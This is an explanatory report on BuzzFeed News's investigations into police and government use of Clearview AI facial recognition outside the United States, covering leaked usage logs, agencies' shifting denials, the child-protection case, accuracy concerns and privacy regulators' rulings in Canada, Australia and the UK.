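# Caroline Haskins and BuzzFeed News on police use of Clearview AI outside the United States

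## Clearview AI and the leaked records, January 2020 to April 2021

Clearview AI is a New York company that sells facial recognition software, mainly to police. A user uploads a photo of a face, and the software searches for that face among billions of images the company has copied from the web. In 2020 and 2021 the American news site BuzzFeed News used leaked company records to report that police and government bodies in at least 24 countries outside the United States had tried the software. Some of these bodies did not know their staff had used it. Privacy regulators in several countries investigated, and some ordered Clearview to delete the data it held on their residents.

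Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz built the company, which they registered in 2017. Ton-That, an Australian-born software developer, became its chief executive. Schwartz had been an adviser to the New York mayor Rudy Giuliani.

### How a search works

Clearview described its methods to Canadian investigators in 2020 and to a British tribunal in 2022, and the two accounts match on the main steps. Clearview starts by scraping, which means automatically copying images and other data from public web pages without asking the people shown. Its programs copy pictures of faces, along with the address of the page, any caption and, for a social media picture, the name on the profile. These programs do not get past passwords, according to the findings quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a British appeal ruling. Many sites also carry a file with instructions for automated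 programs to stay away. Clearview assured the Canadian investigators that its crawler obeyed such files. The British tribunal found that Clearview's own general crawler did, but that outside contractors who scraped single sites for the company ignored them.

A neural network, a program that has learned patterns from examples, then turns each face into a list of numbers. The list is 512 numbers long, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Similar faces produce similar numbers, and the system stores similar lists close together so that it can compare them quickly. Such a list is biometric data, a measurement of the body that can identify a person.

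To identify someone, an officer uploads a photo. The software makes a list of numbers for that face too, compares it with the stored lists and returns thumbnails of the most similar pictures, each with a link to the page it came from. In late 2022, the service showed at most 120 results, the closest first, with a green circle for a very close likeness and an amber one for a weaker likeness. If no stored face was close enough, it returned nothing. The officer, not the software, had to judge whether two photos showed the same person, usually by following the links. A link to a social media profile often leads to a name.

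Clearview said in early 2020 that it had collected more than 3 billion images. The company did not sort them by country, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered it a "relative certainty" that they included millions of images of people in Canada. A person could therefore be in the database even if no police force near them used it.

### One officer at a time

Clearview spread its software through free trials, which usually lasted 30 days. Until March 2020, almost anyone with a police or government email address could open an account without their employer's approval or even knowledge. In an April 2021 investigation, BuzzFeed News compared this approach to that of office software firms such as Slack and Dropbox, which win over individual employees first and let them press their employers to pay. The Canadian investigators also saw the trials as a way to sell accounts.

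Clearview's advertising also encouraged police to try the software and search often. One email to American police, which BuzzFeed News obtained in January 2020, offered the trial "for free with no strings attached". Other messages told officers to "run wild" and to try the software on friends, relatives and celebrities, and the company challenged police in Appleton, Wisconsin, to run 100 searches a week. (Throughout this report, a search is one photo run through the software.) After March 2020, Clearview began to require a superior's approval for a trial and an administrator to oversee its use. The leaked records end in February 2020, before those checks began.

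### The map and the client list

The New York Times brought Clearview AI to public attention on 18 January 2020 with a report that drew on police records. Campaigners had requested the records with the help of MuckRock, a website for public records requests. Clearview told the newspaper that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its software.

The BuzzFeed News reporters on the story were Caroline Haskins, a technology reporter in New York; Ryan Mac, a senior technology reporter in San Francisco; and Logan McDonald, who led the site's technology news working group. Haskins had already asked the police in North Miami, Florida, for every contract, presentation and email about Clearview nearly three weeks before the Times published (Haskins, 2019, *North Miami, Clearview*).

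Haskins and Mac's first story about foreign sales drew on a document obtained through another records request. *Clearview AI Wants To Sell Its Facial Recognition Software To Authoritarian Regimes*, written with McDonald and published on 5 February 2020, described a presentation that Clearview had given to the North Miami Beach police in November 2019. The presentation advertised a "rapid international expansion" with a map of at least 22 more countries. Nine were in the European Union, including Italy, Greece and the Netherlands. The others included the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Brazil, Colombia, Nigeria, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

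The reporters understood the map to show both countries that Clearview had already entered and countries it hoped to enter. Ton-That would not say which were which, though he confirmed relationships with two of the countries. "Clearview is focused on doing business in USA and Canada," he said, adding that many countries had expressed interest. The map was weak evidence of actual use because it was sales material, and the same presentation suggested that police had used Clearview in two New York investigations, a claim the city's police department denied.

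Within weeks, a source gave BuzzFeed News much better evidence in the form of Clearview's own usage logs. BuzzFeed News has not named the source, who feared retribution. The logs list about 2,900 organisations, with the number of log-ins and searches for each and the date of the last search. In its story of 27 February 2020, BuzzFeed News counted only organisations with at least one account and at least one search. These were 2,228 police forces, government bodies, companies and other institutions in 27 countries, including the United States, and together they had run nearly 500,000 searches.

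Most of this activity was American. BuzzFeed News's later investigation attributed almost 340,000 searches to public agencies in the United States. Canada was the largest market abroad, with more than 30 law enforcement agencies. People at the Toronto police had run over 3,400 searches from about 150 accounts, all on free trials, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, appeared as a paying customer. The records also listed more than 320 searches by Interpol, the international police organisation. Interpol confirmed that a few officers in its Crimes Against Children unit had used a 30-day trial, and said the trial was over.

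The entries that drew most attention in Washington were small. In Saudi Arabia, Clearview had given access that same month to the Thakaa Center, a research centre in Riyadh whose clients included the Ministry of Investment. The two entries in the United Arab Emirates were Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund, which had run more than 100 searches, and the police, for the Interior Ministry's Child Protection Center in Abu Dhabi. India's only entry was the city police of Vadodara in Gujarat, who had signed up in January and run a handful of searches. When a reporter asked whether the force was still using facial recognition, the police commissioner, Anupam Singh Gahlaut, texted back, "We have not started yet."

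### Ton-That's assurances and Markey's letters

By then, Ton-That had made several public statements about who could buy the software. On Fox Business in February, he called it "strictly for law enforcement". In an interview with PBS, he said Clearview would never sell to countries "adverse to the US", and named China, Iran and North Korea. When PBS asked about countries where being gay is a crime, he did not answer the question but repeated that the company focused on the United States and Canada.

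The logs are consistent with Clearview's promise about adversaries, since Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are American partners. They contradict the claim that the software was "strictly for law enforcement", because the list included a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investor, and more than 200 companies. The stated focus on North America is harder to call false, since most of the searches were made there, but it left out that people in about two dozen other countries already had accounts. It also left the question about gay rights unanswered. Both Gulf states had laws against gay people, and Clearview had provided its software in both.

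Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had first written to the company on 22 January 2020, asking among other things which agencies used the software. Tor Ekeland, a lawyer for Clearview, replied on 31 January with four paragraphs that did not mention foreign clients, as BuzzFeed News' *Senators Are Probing Clearview AI On The Use Of Facial Recognition* reported. Markey called the reply "unacceptable". He wrote again on 3 March, citing the reports about authoritarian governments. In the main questions, which Senator Markey's office (2020) published, he asked whether Clearview planned to sell outside the United States and how it could guarantee that its technology would not enable repression.

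This time the company answered at length. In a letter of 24 March, Ekeland (2020) acknowledged "limited trial uses" by foreign law enforcement organisations, "including Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, and New Zealand", and said that the RCMP was the only foreign organisation that paid. The word "including" suggests that the list may not be complete, and the letter does not mention the Gulf or India. It also does not give the guarantee that Markey had asked for. Ekeland wrote that Clearview was happy to supply "responsible international partners" in line with American and local law, but that its full client list was confidential. In a further letter in June, about the use of the software in the United States, Markey (2020) complained that the earlier replies had "failed to provide the information necessary" to reassure the public.

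### What the logs can prove

When BuzzFeed News sent Clearview questions about the leaked data in February 2020, Ekeland answered that there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information" but did not identify any. He cited a federal investigation as the reason for not saying more. When the reporters asked again in March 2021, the company neither confirmed nor disputed that the data was authentic.

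There are good reasons to think the leaked data was genuine. BuzzFeed News wrote that it had authenticated the logs, though it did not explain how. On 26 February 2020, the day before the story appeared, Clearview admitted that an intruder had gained access to its customer list. Ekeland later told Markey that the intruder had accessed a list of client organisations, with the number of accounts each held and the number of searches each had run. The logs contained nearly the same information. BuzzFeed News did not say whether its source was involved in the intrusion, and the ACLU (2020), the American civil liberties group, said only that the list had "reportedly" come out through a security flaw.

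Some entries also match what Clearview disclosed elsewhere. The RCMP appears as a paying customer in both the logs and Ekeland's letter. The company confirmed 48 Canadian accounts to the investigators, while the Toronto police alone had about 150, probably because the 48 are organisations and the 150 are individual users. The investigators noted that most of the trial accounts had run tens or hundreds of searches and one had run thousands, which is consistent with Toronto's total of 3,400. For the United Kingdom, the Upper Tribunal recorded 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020. The logs gave London's Metropolitan Police more than 170, which is compatible with that total but only weak evidence that the logs are accurate.

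Even if the logs are genuine, the meaning of an entry is uncertain because they count searches of every kind. People who had used the software told BuzzFeed News about trade show demonstrations and officers looking up colleagues as a test, as well as real attempts to find suspects. A hundred searches may therefore represent a hundred investigations or one officer trying out the software. The fields that BuzzFeed News described do not include the case behind a search, what the software returned or whether an arrest followed. An entry under a police force's name may reflect one employee who signed up with a work email address but had no permission to use the software. The data covers only 2018 to February 2020, so it would not show whether an organisation started or stopped using the software after that.

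The reporters also found misspelled names and organisations placed in the wrong state, according to BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, the searchable list of American agencies that accompanied the April 2021 investigation. They corrected what they could confirm and removed any organisation they could not confirm existed. They warned readers that an agency's presence on the list did not mean they had confirmed that it used the tool.

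That American investigation is the largest test of the logs so far, because the reporters asked all 1,803 agencies on the list about the data. ID Tech Wire's *Searchable list documents US government agencies that have used Clearview AI* reports that 335 agencies confirmed that employees had used the software, 210 denied it, 97 replied without saying either way, and 1,161 did not reply. (BuzzFeed News later moved two agencies from the last group to the first.) About six in ten of the agencies that gave a clear answer confirmed what the logs showed. Nearly two thirds of the list did not reply, and we don't know how they would have answered.

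The denials from the 210 agencies that stood by them are less reliable than they seem. A spokesperson asked about Clearview will probably look for a contract or an invoice, but a free trial leaves neither, and the officer who signed up may have told nobody. Another 69 agencies first denied any use, then checked further and found that their staff had used the software, so about a quarter of the 279 initial denials turned out to be wrong. In Chula Vista, California, police captain Eric Thunberg insisted that officers could not sign up on their own, then discovered that a small number had done so in 2019. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," he told BuzzFeed News.

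A police force can truthfully say "We have no contract with Clearview" and "we do not use Clearview" even if its officers ran hundreds of searches on a trial that has since expired. A denial is more credible when the agency has questioned its staff or searched its email for sign-up messages, and when it explicitly denies past use.

The logs list more than 7,800 searches under the sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, one of the highest totals for any American police body, but a spokesperson denied that the office used Clearview. That many searches would be hard to miss, but the entry may be wrong, and an outsider cannot tell without the names of the account holders.

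## What the August 2021 investigation found, and what officials said

BuzzFeed News returned to the foreign entries in the usage logs on 25 August 2021, with Mac and Haskins again among the reporters. According to *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021), people at police forces, prosecutors' offices, universities and interior ministries in 24 countries outside the United States had run nearly 14,000 searches. Alongside the article, BuzzFeed News published the agency table, a searchable list of 88 public bodies. The logs still ended in February 2020, so much of the new information came from the agencies, which the reporters had asked to explain their entries.

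The figure of 24 countries is lower than the 27 in the February 2020 story because the earlier total included the United States and private companies, while the agency table covers only government-affiliated and taxpayer-funded bodies. In 2020 BuzzFeed News named 22 foreign countries where police or government bodies had used the software, and separately described users in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These are probably the 24 countries in the later count.

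American public agencies ran nearly 340,000 searches, and organizations outside the United States ran about 4% of the combined total. There were few foreign organizations, and they averaged about 160 searches each, not far below the American average of about 190. A handful of heavy users raised the foreign average. The Toronto police alone ran more than 3,400 searches, about a quarter of all those outside the United States.

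| Country or organisation | Public bodies in the logs | Searches BuzzFeed News reported |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | At least 41 | Over 4,600 at five named bodies, including 3,400 in Toronto |
| Brazil | 9 | Over 1,250 at all nine |
| Australia | 4 | Over 1,100 at three named bodies, including 1,000 in Queensland |
| United Kingdom | Total not given in the article | Over 650 at two named bodies |
| France | Interior ministry named | Over 400 |
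| Interpol | International body | Over 300 |
| Italy | State police named | Over 130 |
| Finland | National Bureau of Investigation named | Nearly 120 |

The logs showed more than 500 searches by the National Crime Agency, which handles serious and organised crime, and more than 150 by the Metropolitan Police. The Upper Tribunal's later count of 721 British trial searches helps to test these figures. Together they come to more than 650, which is close to the tribunal's total and consistent with it.

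### The taskforce in The Hague

Several of the European entries trace back to one event. In October 2019, officers from 21 countries and Interpol spent two weeks at the headquarters of Europol, the EU's police agency, in The Hague for the Victim Identification Taskforce. At this recurring meeting, specialists examine seized images and videos of child sexual abuse to try to identify the children. They also show one another the tools they use, and somebody showed them Clearview at the 2019 meeting.

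The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, asked Europol in February 2020 whether it used Clearview or had any link to it. Europol said it was not using any Clearview product. After newspapers reported the demonstration in March, Europol confirmed that an outside participant had given one, but said that its own staff had not used the tool and that Europol had not endorsed it. The supervisor added in its opinion (EDPS, 2022) that the presenter had searched with one or more photos that Europol had supplied, and that Europol had kept no record of which ones. The supervisor advised Europol not to allow this again.

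Europol would not tell BuzzFeed News who the presenter was, and the published opinion has the name blacked out. But Belgium's interior minister, Annelies Verlinden, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October 2021 that the FBI had presented the tool, according to the transcript from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2021).

Officers who attended came away with a more favourable impression than Europol's statement suggests. Finnish police later said that the presentation had recommended Clearview for child exploitation cases and had left participants believing that the system did not store searches. The head of the Belgian federal police wrote that Europol itself had made trial licences available to participants. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Europol's position, although an outside presenter could have recommended the tool and provided the trials without Europol's endorsement.

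The taskforce accounts for only part of the foreign use. Police in Belgium, Finland and Sweden linked their searches to it or to a Europol course. But most of the searches in the table above took place in Canada, Brazil and Australia, and the Australian Federal Police said they had heard of Clearview through a network of agencies that work on child exploitation.

### Denials that did not last

In March 2021, BuzzFeed News asked whether Finnish authorities had used Clearview. A day later, Finland's National Bureau of Investigation, which deals with serious crime, said no, according to Yle's *Finnish police denied, then admitted using controversial facial recognition app* (2021). About a week after that, the reporters told the bureau about roughly 120 searches. The bureau looked into it and confirmed the number within weeks of its first answer. Its leaders had not known about the searches until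 then.

The unit responsible had run a trial in early 2020. Officers cropped the images to show only the face of the person they wanted to identify. They got one hit, which led to work with social authorities but no criminal investigation, according to the National Bureau of Investigation's *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*. The bureau concluded that the software was unsuitable.

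Belgium's police data watchdog, the Organe de contrôle de l'information policière, asked in March 2020 whether any Belgian force was using or trying facial recognition. The answer, given in May on behalf of the police, was that the federal force had no knowledge of this "at organisational level". The watchdog took that as a no, and for more than a year it told journalists that Belgian police did not use Clearview. The Brussels Times reported that the federal police formally denied using it again after the August 2021 article listed them with 101 to 500 searches.

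The watchdog wrote to the head of the federal police two days after the article appeared. This time the force carried out an internal inquiry and asked Clearview for its records. Verlinden then told parliament that two investigators had held trial licences at the taskforce and had run a limited number of searches, using pictures of themselves and pictures from foreign cases. Nabil Boukili, a member of parliament, replied that the police had lied twice.

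The watchdog found that the officers' own directorate had known of the searches by word of mouth straight after the taskforce, and in writing by 7 November 2019, six months before the police told the watchdog otherwise. Frank Schuermans of the watchdog said at a hearing that the directorate had also kept this from the head of the force, "intentionally or not" (summarised in Chanson, 2022, *Enquête de contrôle de l'Organe de contrôle de l'information policière*). The head of the force blamed a combination of circumstances. The evidence fits a failure to pass information upwards at least as well as it fits a deliberate lie from the top.

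The logs correctly showed that Belgian officers had used the software, which the force had denied twice. However, Clearview told the police that the total was 78 searches, which is below the table's range. The police may have missed some accounts, since their inquiry first described two users and later found three accounts. Clearview may also have counted differently the second time. Either way, the Belgian figure is doubtful, though the Finnish one held up.

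In Canada, Margherita Vittorelli, a spokesperson for Saskatchewan's justice ministry, at first said employees had not used Clearview. The logs showed more than 70 searches by the ministry's public prosecutions office. After several more questions, Vittorelli said the ministry had found "standalone instances where ministry staff did use a trial version". She added that prosecutors had not used it to support a case, and that the ministry had told staff to stop.

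The Toronto police admitted in early 2020, a month after denying any use, that officers had used Clearview AI, according to a Canadian news report reposted by COBP, a Montreal group that campaigns against police brutality. Some officers had started using the software in October 2019, and the chief, Mark Saunders, ordered them to stop when he learned of it on 5 February 2020. If the 3,400 searches all took place between those dates, the force averaged more than 25 a day. The police did not respond to BuzzFeed News in 2021.

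The Australian Federal Police also changed their account of using Clearview. In February 2020 they said they did not use it and would not explain the more than 100 searches in the logs. Later that year they told a parliamentary review that Clearview had sent trial invitations to nine officers, and that seven had activated the trial and run searches for a child exploitation centre the force leads, according to iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI*. The force explained its earlier denials by saying there had been "no visibility" of the trial outside that centre's command. By August 2021 its spokesperson had described the trial to BuzzFeed News as "a limited pilot". The two accounts give different start dates, one 2 November 2019 and the other 2 December.

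Victoria Police also denied using the software until Justin Warren, an IT consultant, obtained documents through a freedom of information request showing that at least five officers had signed up. iTnews reported the admission in *Victoria Police admits officers trialled Clearview AI facial recognition tool*. The force told BuzzFeed News in 2021 that it had looked at the technology and deemed it "unsuitable".

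Officials in Finland and Saskatchewan changed their first answers only because a reporter had a specific entry and kept asking. In Belgium, the body that supervises police data asked formally and still did not get a correct answer.

### Officers acting on their own

Some forces admitted using Clearview AI but said their leaders had not known. A detective in the technological crimes unit of the Niagara police, in Ontario, had run more than 650 searches on a free trial, more than the entire RCMP had run. A spokesperson said the detective was working on an investigation, which she did not describe, and that neither senior officers nor the chief had known about the use. The force stopped using Clearview AI after the privacy commissioner raised concerns.

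The Swedish police said a few employees had used Clearview for a short time, partly in connection with a Europol course. "The police authority did not know and had not approved the use," a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News. Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, also noted that the employees had no prior authorisation, but it held the force responsible and fined it.

Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told BuzzFeed News he found it "quite unbelievable" that authorities had not known. He said that European law allows police to use biometric data only under strict conditions, and that a force cannot judge whether a search meets those conditions if it does not know its officers are searching.

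### Defence, silence and flat denial

The RCMP, a paying customer with more than 450 searches, defended its use of the software most openly. In February 2020 it said it had used the software in 15 cases of online child sexual exploitation and had rescued two children. It later disputed the privacy commissioner's finding that its use had broken the law. Interpol also acknowledged its trial but said it did not use the software in its daily work. Police in Timmins, an Ontario city of 41,000 people, acknowledged more than 120 searches and said none had led to an arrest.

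The Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency declined to comment. In 2020, the National Crime Agency had said only that it "deploys numerous specialist capabilities" against online offenders. In Brazil, the public prosecutors of Pernambuco said that their office "does not provide information on matters of institutional security". None of the other eight Brazilian bodies, which included the federal police, gave an explanation. The Queensland police, with more than 1,000 searches, and Italy's state police did not reply. A refusal to comment is very weak evidence of whether an entry is right. In the British case, the tribunal's total is better evidence than anything the two agencies said.

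A few organizations contradicted the logs and did not later change their answers. France's interior ministry said it had no information on Clearview, although the logs listed more than 400 searches by people associated with it. Mubadala, the Emirati sovereign wealth fund, said it did not use the software at any of its facilities. Its statement was in the present tense, so it does not rule out an earlier trial.

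The Dutch government gave a similar but more careful answer. The agency table listed the national police with 51 to 100 searches, and two members of parliament asked why the government had earlier said it knew of no Dutch investigators working with Clearview, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Ginneken (D66) en Bouchallikh (GroenLinks)* (2021). The government replied, in a document also published by the Tweede Kamer, that the police had found no sign of Clearview in their financial records or in the departments that handle digital investigations. A free trial would not appear in financial records, so checking them could not rule one out. The government seems to have recognized this, because it added that an individual officer might have visited Clearview's website and run some searches.

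Ton-That told BuzzFeed News that its reporting contained "inaccuracies" but would not name them. Ekeland had done much the same in 2020. Ton-That said that demand from abroad had been "tremendous" but that Clearview's main focus was the United States. He also said that the company had no contracts in the EU and did not currently offer the software there, but he would not say when it had stopped.

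The 4% share fits his description of the company's focus, but Clearview was also preparing to sell in other regions. In August 2020, its executives were listed on the registration papers of new companies in Panama and Singapore. One executive, Thomas Mulcaire, said in a deposition for an American lawsuit that the Panama company might do business with police in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Singapore company with police in Asia. Neither company had any clients yet.

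### The case for child protection

Most of the agencies that defended or explained their use of Clearview AI said the purpose was to find victims of child sexual abuse. This is the strongest argument for the software. The abuse may still be going on, and an investigator may have a clear picture of the child's face but not know the child's name or country. If a relative has posted a photo of the child on social media, a search could provide both within seconds.

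The results that agencies reported from their trials give the argument only limited support. The strongest came from the RCMP, which reported rescuing two children. The Finnish unit got one hit in about 120 searches, and the Belgian officers said their 78 searches had not helped any Belgian investigation. Nobody outside the forces could easily check these results. The Belgian watchdog found no trace of the searches in police databases and had to rely on what the two investigators told it.

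Jake Wiener, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research and campaign group, argued that police did not need Clearview for this work. "There are robust databases and methods that already exist," he told BuzzFeed News, adding that these do not depend on collecting billions of people's photos without permission. The taskforce did have such resources, including Interpol's database of child abuse images. But Wiener's reply does not fully answer the argument for Clearview, because a police database can show that the same child appears in several sets of images yet may hold no name for a child whom no force has identified. Judging whether police needed Clearview requires knowing how many more children they would find with it than with the tools they had, and none of the trials measured that.

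The searches also compromise the children's privacy, because officers send the victim's face to a private American company. The Belgian watchdog pointed out that police then lose control over how long the company keeps the picture and what it does with it. The investigators had seen no legal problem and thought of Clearview as something like a Google search. The Finnish officers had understood that the system did not store searches.

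The agencies that cited child protection, which were the RCMP, Interpol, the Australian Federal Police and the Finnish and Belgian units, together ran a little over 1,000 searches, less than a tenth of the foreign total. Adding the National Crime Agency, which referred more generally to online offenders, brings the share to about 11%. The rest may include more child abuse cases, but the heaviest users did not say what they were looking for, and the Queensland entry included a homicide unit.

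### Accuracy and wrongful arrests

Clearview had told police in its documents that the software was 100% accurate. BuzzFeed News wrote that its reporters had seen it misidentify people. Clearview did not answer their questions about accuracy. The article instead quoted a March 2021 statement to the site in which Ton-That cited independent testing and said "there have been no reported wrongful arrests" linked to the software.

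*(The company repeated the claim the following year, when* Ton-That (2022), in *Response from Clearview AI to allegations that it enables surveillance**, wrote that it knew of no such arrest.)*

In October 2021, Clearview entered a better test, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ranked among the top ten of about 300 algorithms. The test measured how well algorithms could tell whether two photos showed the same person. Police use Clearview for a harder task, finding an unknown face among billions, where far more strangers happen to look alike. Schmon said in the August article that the software gives a probability that two faces match, which an officer can easily mistake for a fact.

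The lack of reported wrongful arrests was weak evidence that none had occurred. People can report a mistake caused by Clearview only if they know police used it, and many police leaders did not know their own officers had. Cases have since come to light. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, lists Quran Reid among people allegedly wrongly accused after facial recognition matches, and names Clearview as the alleged developer.

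In March 2026 American news outlets reported a clearer case. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had arrested a Tennessee woman for bank fraud after a Clearview match and had her extradited. She had never been to North Dakota, and there was evidence that she was shopping in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The software had matched the wrong person, but the police had also failed to make the ordinary checks that would have cleared her.

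Both cases are from the United States. None of the foreign agencies quoted in August 2021 reported an arrest, rightful or wrongful, based on a match, but most did not say what they had done with their results. A false match in a search for a child victim would do a different kind of harm, by sending investigators to the wrong family while the real victim remained unidentified.

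## What privacy regulators decided, 2020 to 2021

Privacy regulators had to decide whether Clearview broke the law by building its database from photos of people who had not agreed to it, and whether police forces broke the law when their officers ran searches. The answers could differ because companies and police often answer to different laws, and because Clearview could keep a person's face in its database long after police in that person's country had stopped using the service.

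Regulators in Canada and Australia ruled on both Clearview and their national police forces. Regulators in Sweden and Finland ruled only on their police, and those in Hamburg, France and the UK acted only against Clearview.

### Canada's finding against Clearview

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation in February 2020. In March, Clearview suspended every Canadian user except the RCMP. In July it left Canada and told the regulators this was in response to their investigation, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020). The regulators continued investigating, partly because they had not settled what would happen to the data Clearview already held.

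The Canadian regulators published their findings on 2 February 2021. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent, which Canadian law generally requires before a company collects personal information. Consent must be explicit if the information is sensitive or if people would not expect the use. The regulators considered facial biometric data particularly sensitive because people cannot easily change their faces and anyone who holds the data can look for the same face across the internet.

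Clearview argued that it did not need people's consent because Canadian privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information, which it took to cover any public website. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners answered that the phrase has a narrower legal meaning. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia rules list the sources that count, such as directories, registries and publications. The regulators did not accept that a social media page was a publication, partly because its owner can change it, delete it or limit who sees it. Even for a publication, the federal exception applies only if the person it describes supplied the information, and other people had uploaded many of the photos that Clearview scraped. Quebec exempts only information that a law makes public.

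The regulators also found that consent would not have been enough, because Canadian law limits companies to purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. People had posted the photos for unrelated reasons, police would often use them against the person shown, and the vast majority of people in the database would never have anything to do with a crime. The federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, later wrote that billions of people had in effect been put in a "24/7" police line-up.

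Clearview replied that it helped police solve serious crimes, and that searching for someone's face did no more harm than searching for their name on Google. It asked why the regulators were treating it differently from other search engines. They declined to make the comparison because they were investigating only Clearview. This left one of the company's better arguments without a direct answer, though their reasoning contains part of an answer. They treated the list of numbers made from each face as a second collection of personal information, separate from the copying of the photo. A search engine can index a page that names someone without measuring anyone's face, whereas Clearview measured every face it found and kept the results even after the photo had disappeared from the web.

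Late in the investigation, Clearview also argued that Canadian law did not apply to it because it did nothing in Canada. The regulators pointed to its marketing to Canadian police and the thousands of searches Canadian users had run. Clearview also invoked freedom of expression, but Quebec's regulator answered that the company had not shown how its activities expressed any message.

The regulators recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete the ones it had. Clearview rejected the findings. It had suggested that the regulators suspend the case without publishing a report, and said it was "prepared to consider" staying out of Canada for another two years. It also offered to try to limit its use of any images it could identify as Canadian, but this offer was weak because the company did not sort its images by country.

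The federal commissioner could not order Clearview to comply and would have had to go to court. The three provincial regulators had that power and warned Clearview that they would seek binding orders, as the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia recorded. They issued the orders in December 2021.

### Canada's finding against the RCMP

The case against the RCMP fell under the Privacy Act, which covers federal bodies. Section 4 allows them to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of their programmes or activities. In June 2021, Therrien reasoned that only lawful activities count, so the RCMP broke the law by collecting images from Clearview, which had gathered them unlawfully. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), a special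 report to Parliament, any other reading would let government bodies reward companies that collect data unlawfully.

The RCMP disagreed, saying that section 4 does not expressly require police to check how a supplier got its data, that the force had reasonably relied on Clearview's word that the images were public, and that it lacked the expertise to judge whether a company was obeying privacy law. Therrien had a strong practical argument, because without such a duty police could buy data that nobody was allowed to collect. His reading of the law is less certain. He asked Parliament to amend the Privacy Act to clarify the duty, which suggests that the existing text leaves room for doubt. The finding against the RCMP also depended on the finding against Clearview, so it would have no basis if a court decided that Clearview had collected the images lawfully.

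The investigation also cast doubt on what the RCMP had said about its searches. In February 2020, the RCMP (2020) announced that trained specialists used the software mainly to find and rescue abused children, and that a few other units had made "limited use" of it. In May, it told the commissioner that it had used Clearview 78 times: 19 times to try to identify victims, 14 to try to find suspects on the run, and 45 to test the software with pictures of the officers themselves, other people who had agreed, or objects.

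Clearview's records showed 521 searches from RCMP accounts, only 33 of them from accounts labelled for victim identification. The RCMP explained that one "use" could involve several searches for the same person, for example with photos of a child at different ages. That is plausible, but the RCMP could not show which searches belonged to which case. The commissioner concluded that the RCMP had not accounted for about 85% of the searches.

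The total fits the leaked usage logs, which show that the RCMP had run more than 450 searches by February 2020, about five months before it lost access. But the breakdown weakens the child protection defence. The RCMP ran a large share of the searches by agencies that cited child protection, and only about 6% of its searches appear to have been to identify victims.

The RCMP never accepted that it had broken the law, and it said it had no legal duty to check whether suppliers comply with Canadian privacy law. But it agreed to follow the recommendations within a year. These included making those checks, training staff, and keeping track of new investigative technology.

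### Australia's two decisions

Sadler reported in *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians* that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) began looking into Clearview in January 2020 and opened a formal investigation in March. In July, the OAIC began working with the ICO, the British regulator. According to the OAIC (2021), the two gathered evidence together but decided the case separately, each under its own country's law.

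In a decision published on 3 November 2021, Australia's information commissioner, Angelene Falk, found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means, and had not taken reasonable steps to tell people about it. The Canadian regulators had raised concerns about accuracy without ruling on it. Falk also found that Clearview had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the information it disclosed was accurate, according to the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021). She ordered the company to stop collecting the faces of people in Australia and gave it 90 days to destroy those it held. She had no power to fine the company directly, and she did not ask a court to do it.

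As in Canada, Clearview argued that it was outside Australia's jurisdiction. It also claimed that its annual turnover was below A$3 million, which would have exempted it as a small business, but Falk said it had provided "no evidence" for this. On consent, she found that uploading a photo to social media does not "unambiguously indicate agreement" to an unknown company collecting it for profit. By then Clearview had a policy of refusing Australian customers, but it gave her no evidence that it had stopped collecting images of Australians' faces or showing them to users elsewhere.

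Falk's decision on the Australian Federal Police followed on 16 December 2021. She based it on the force's failure to assess privacy risks, not on whether police may use data that a company has collected unlawfully, which was the issue in the Canadian case against the RCMP. Australian government agencies must complete a privacy impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's privacy, before any project where those risks are high. The force had not done one, according to the OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021). It also had not assessed Clearview's security or accuracy before officers sent the company facial images of victims and suspects.

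This finding is narrower than Therrien's but harder to dispute, because the breach would stand even if Clearview's database were legal. It also leaves open whether police could use a similar service after a proper assessment, though Falk said that some projects may be so intrusive that they should not go ahead.

The decision also showed that the force knew little about its own trial. barnoldlaw's *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021), a legal blog post, quotes passages that mention ten staff who registered for accounts, more than the police had reported to parliament. The force had no logs of their use, and for many searches it did not know which picture the officer had uploaded. In February 2020, weeks after the trial ended, it had refused three freedom of information requests, saying it had found no information about Clearview. Falk ordered it to hire an independent assessor and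 update its privacy training.

InnovationAus noted that police in Victoria, Queensland and South Australia had also used free trials, but the OAIC's investigation of police use covered only the federal force. The ruling therefore did not cover the Queensland police, who had the largest Australian entry BuzzFeed News reported.

### Why the UK acted against the company

On 29 November 2021 the ICO announced that it intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million. The law firm Clifford Chance wrote in its summary, *ICO proposes to fine Clearview AI £17 million* (2021), that this would have been the ICO's third largest fine. The ICO also gave Clearview provisional notice to stop processing the data of people in the UK and to delete it. Clearview could respond before the ICO made a final decision.

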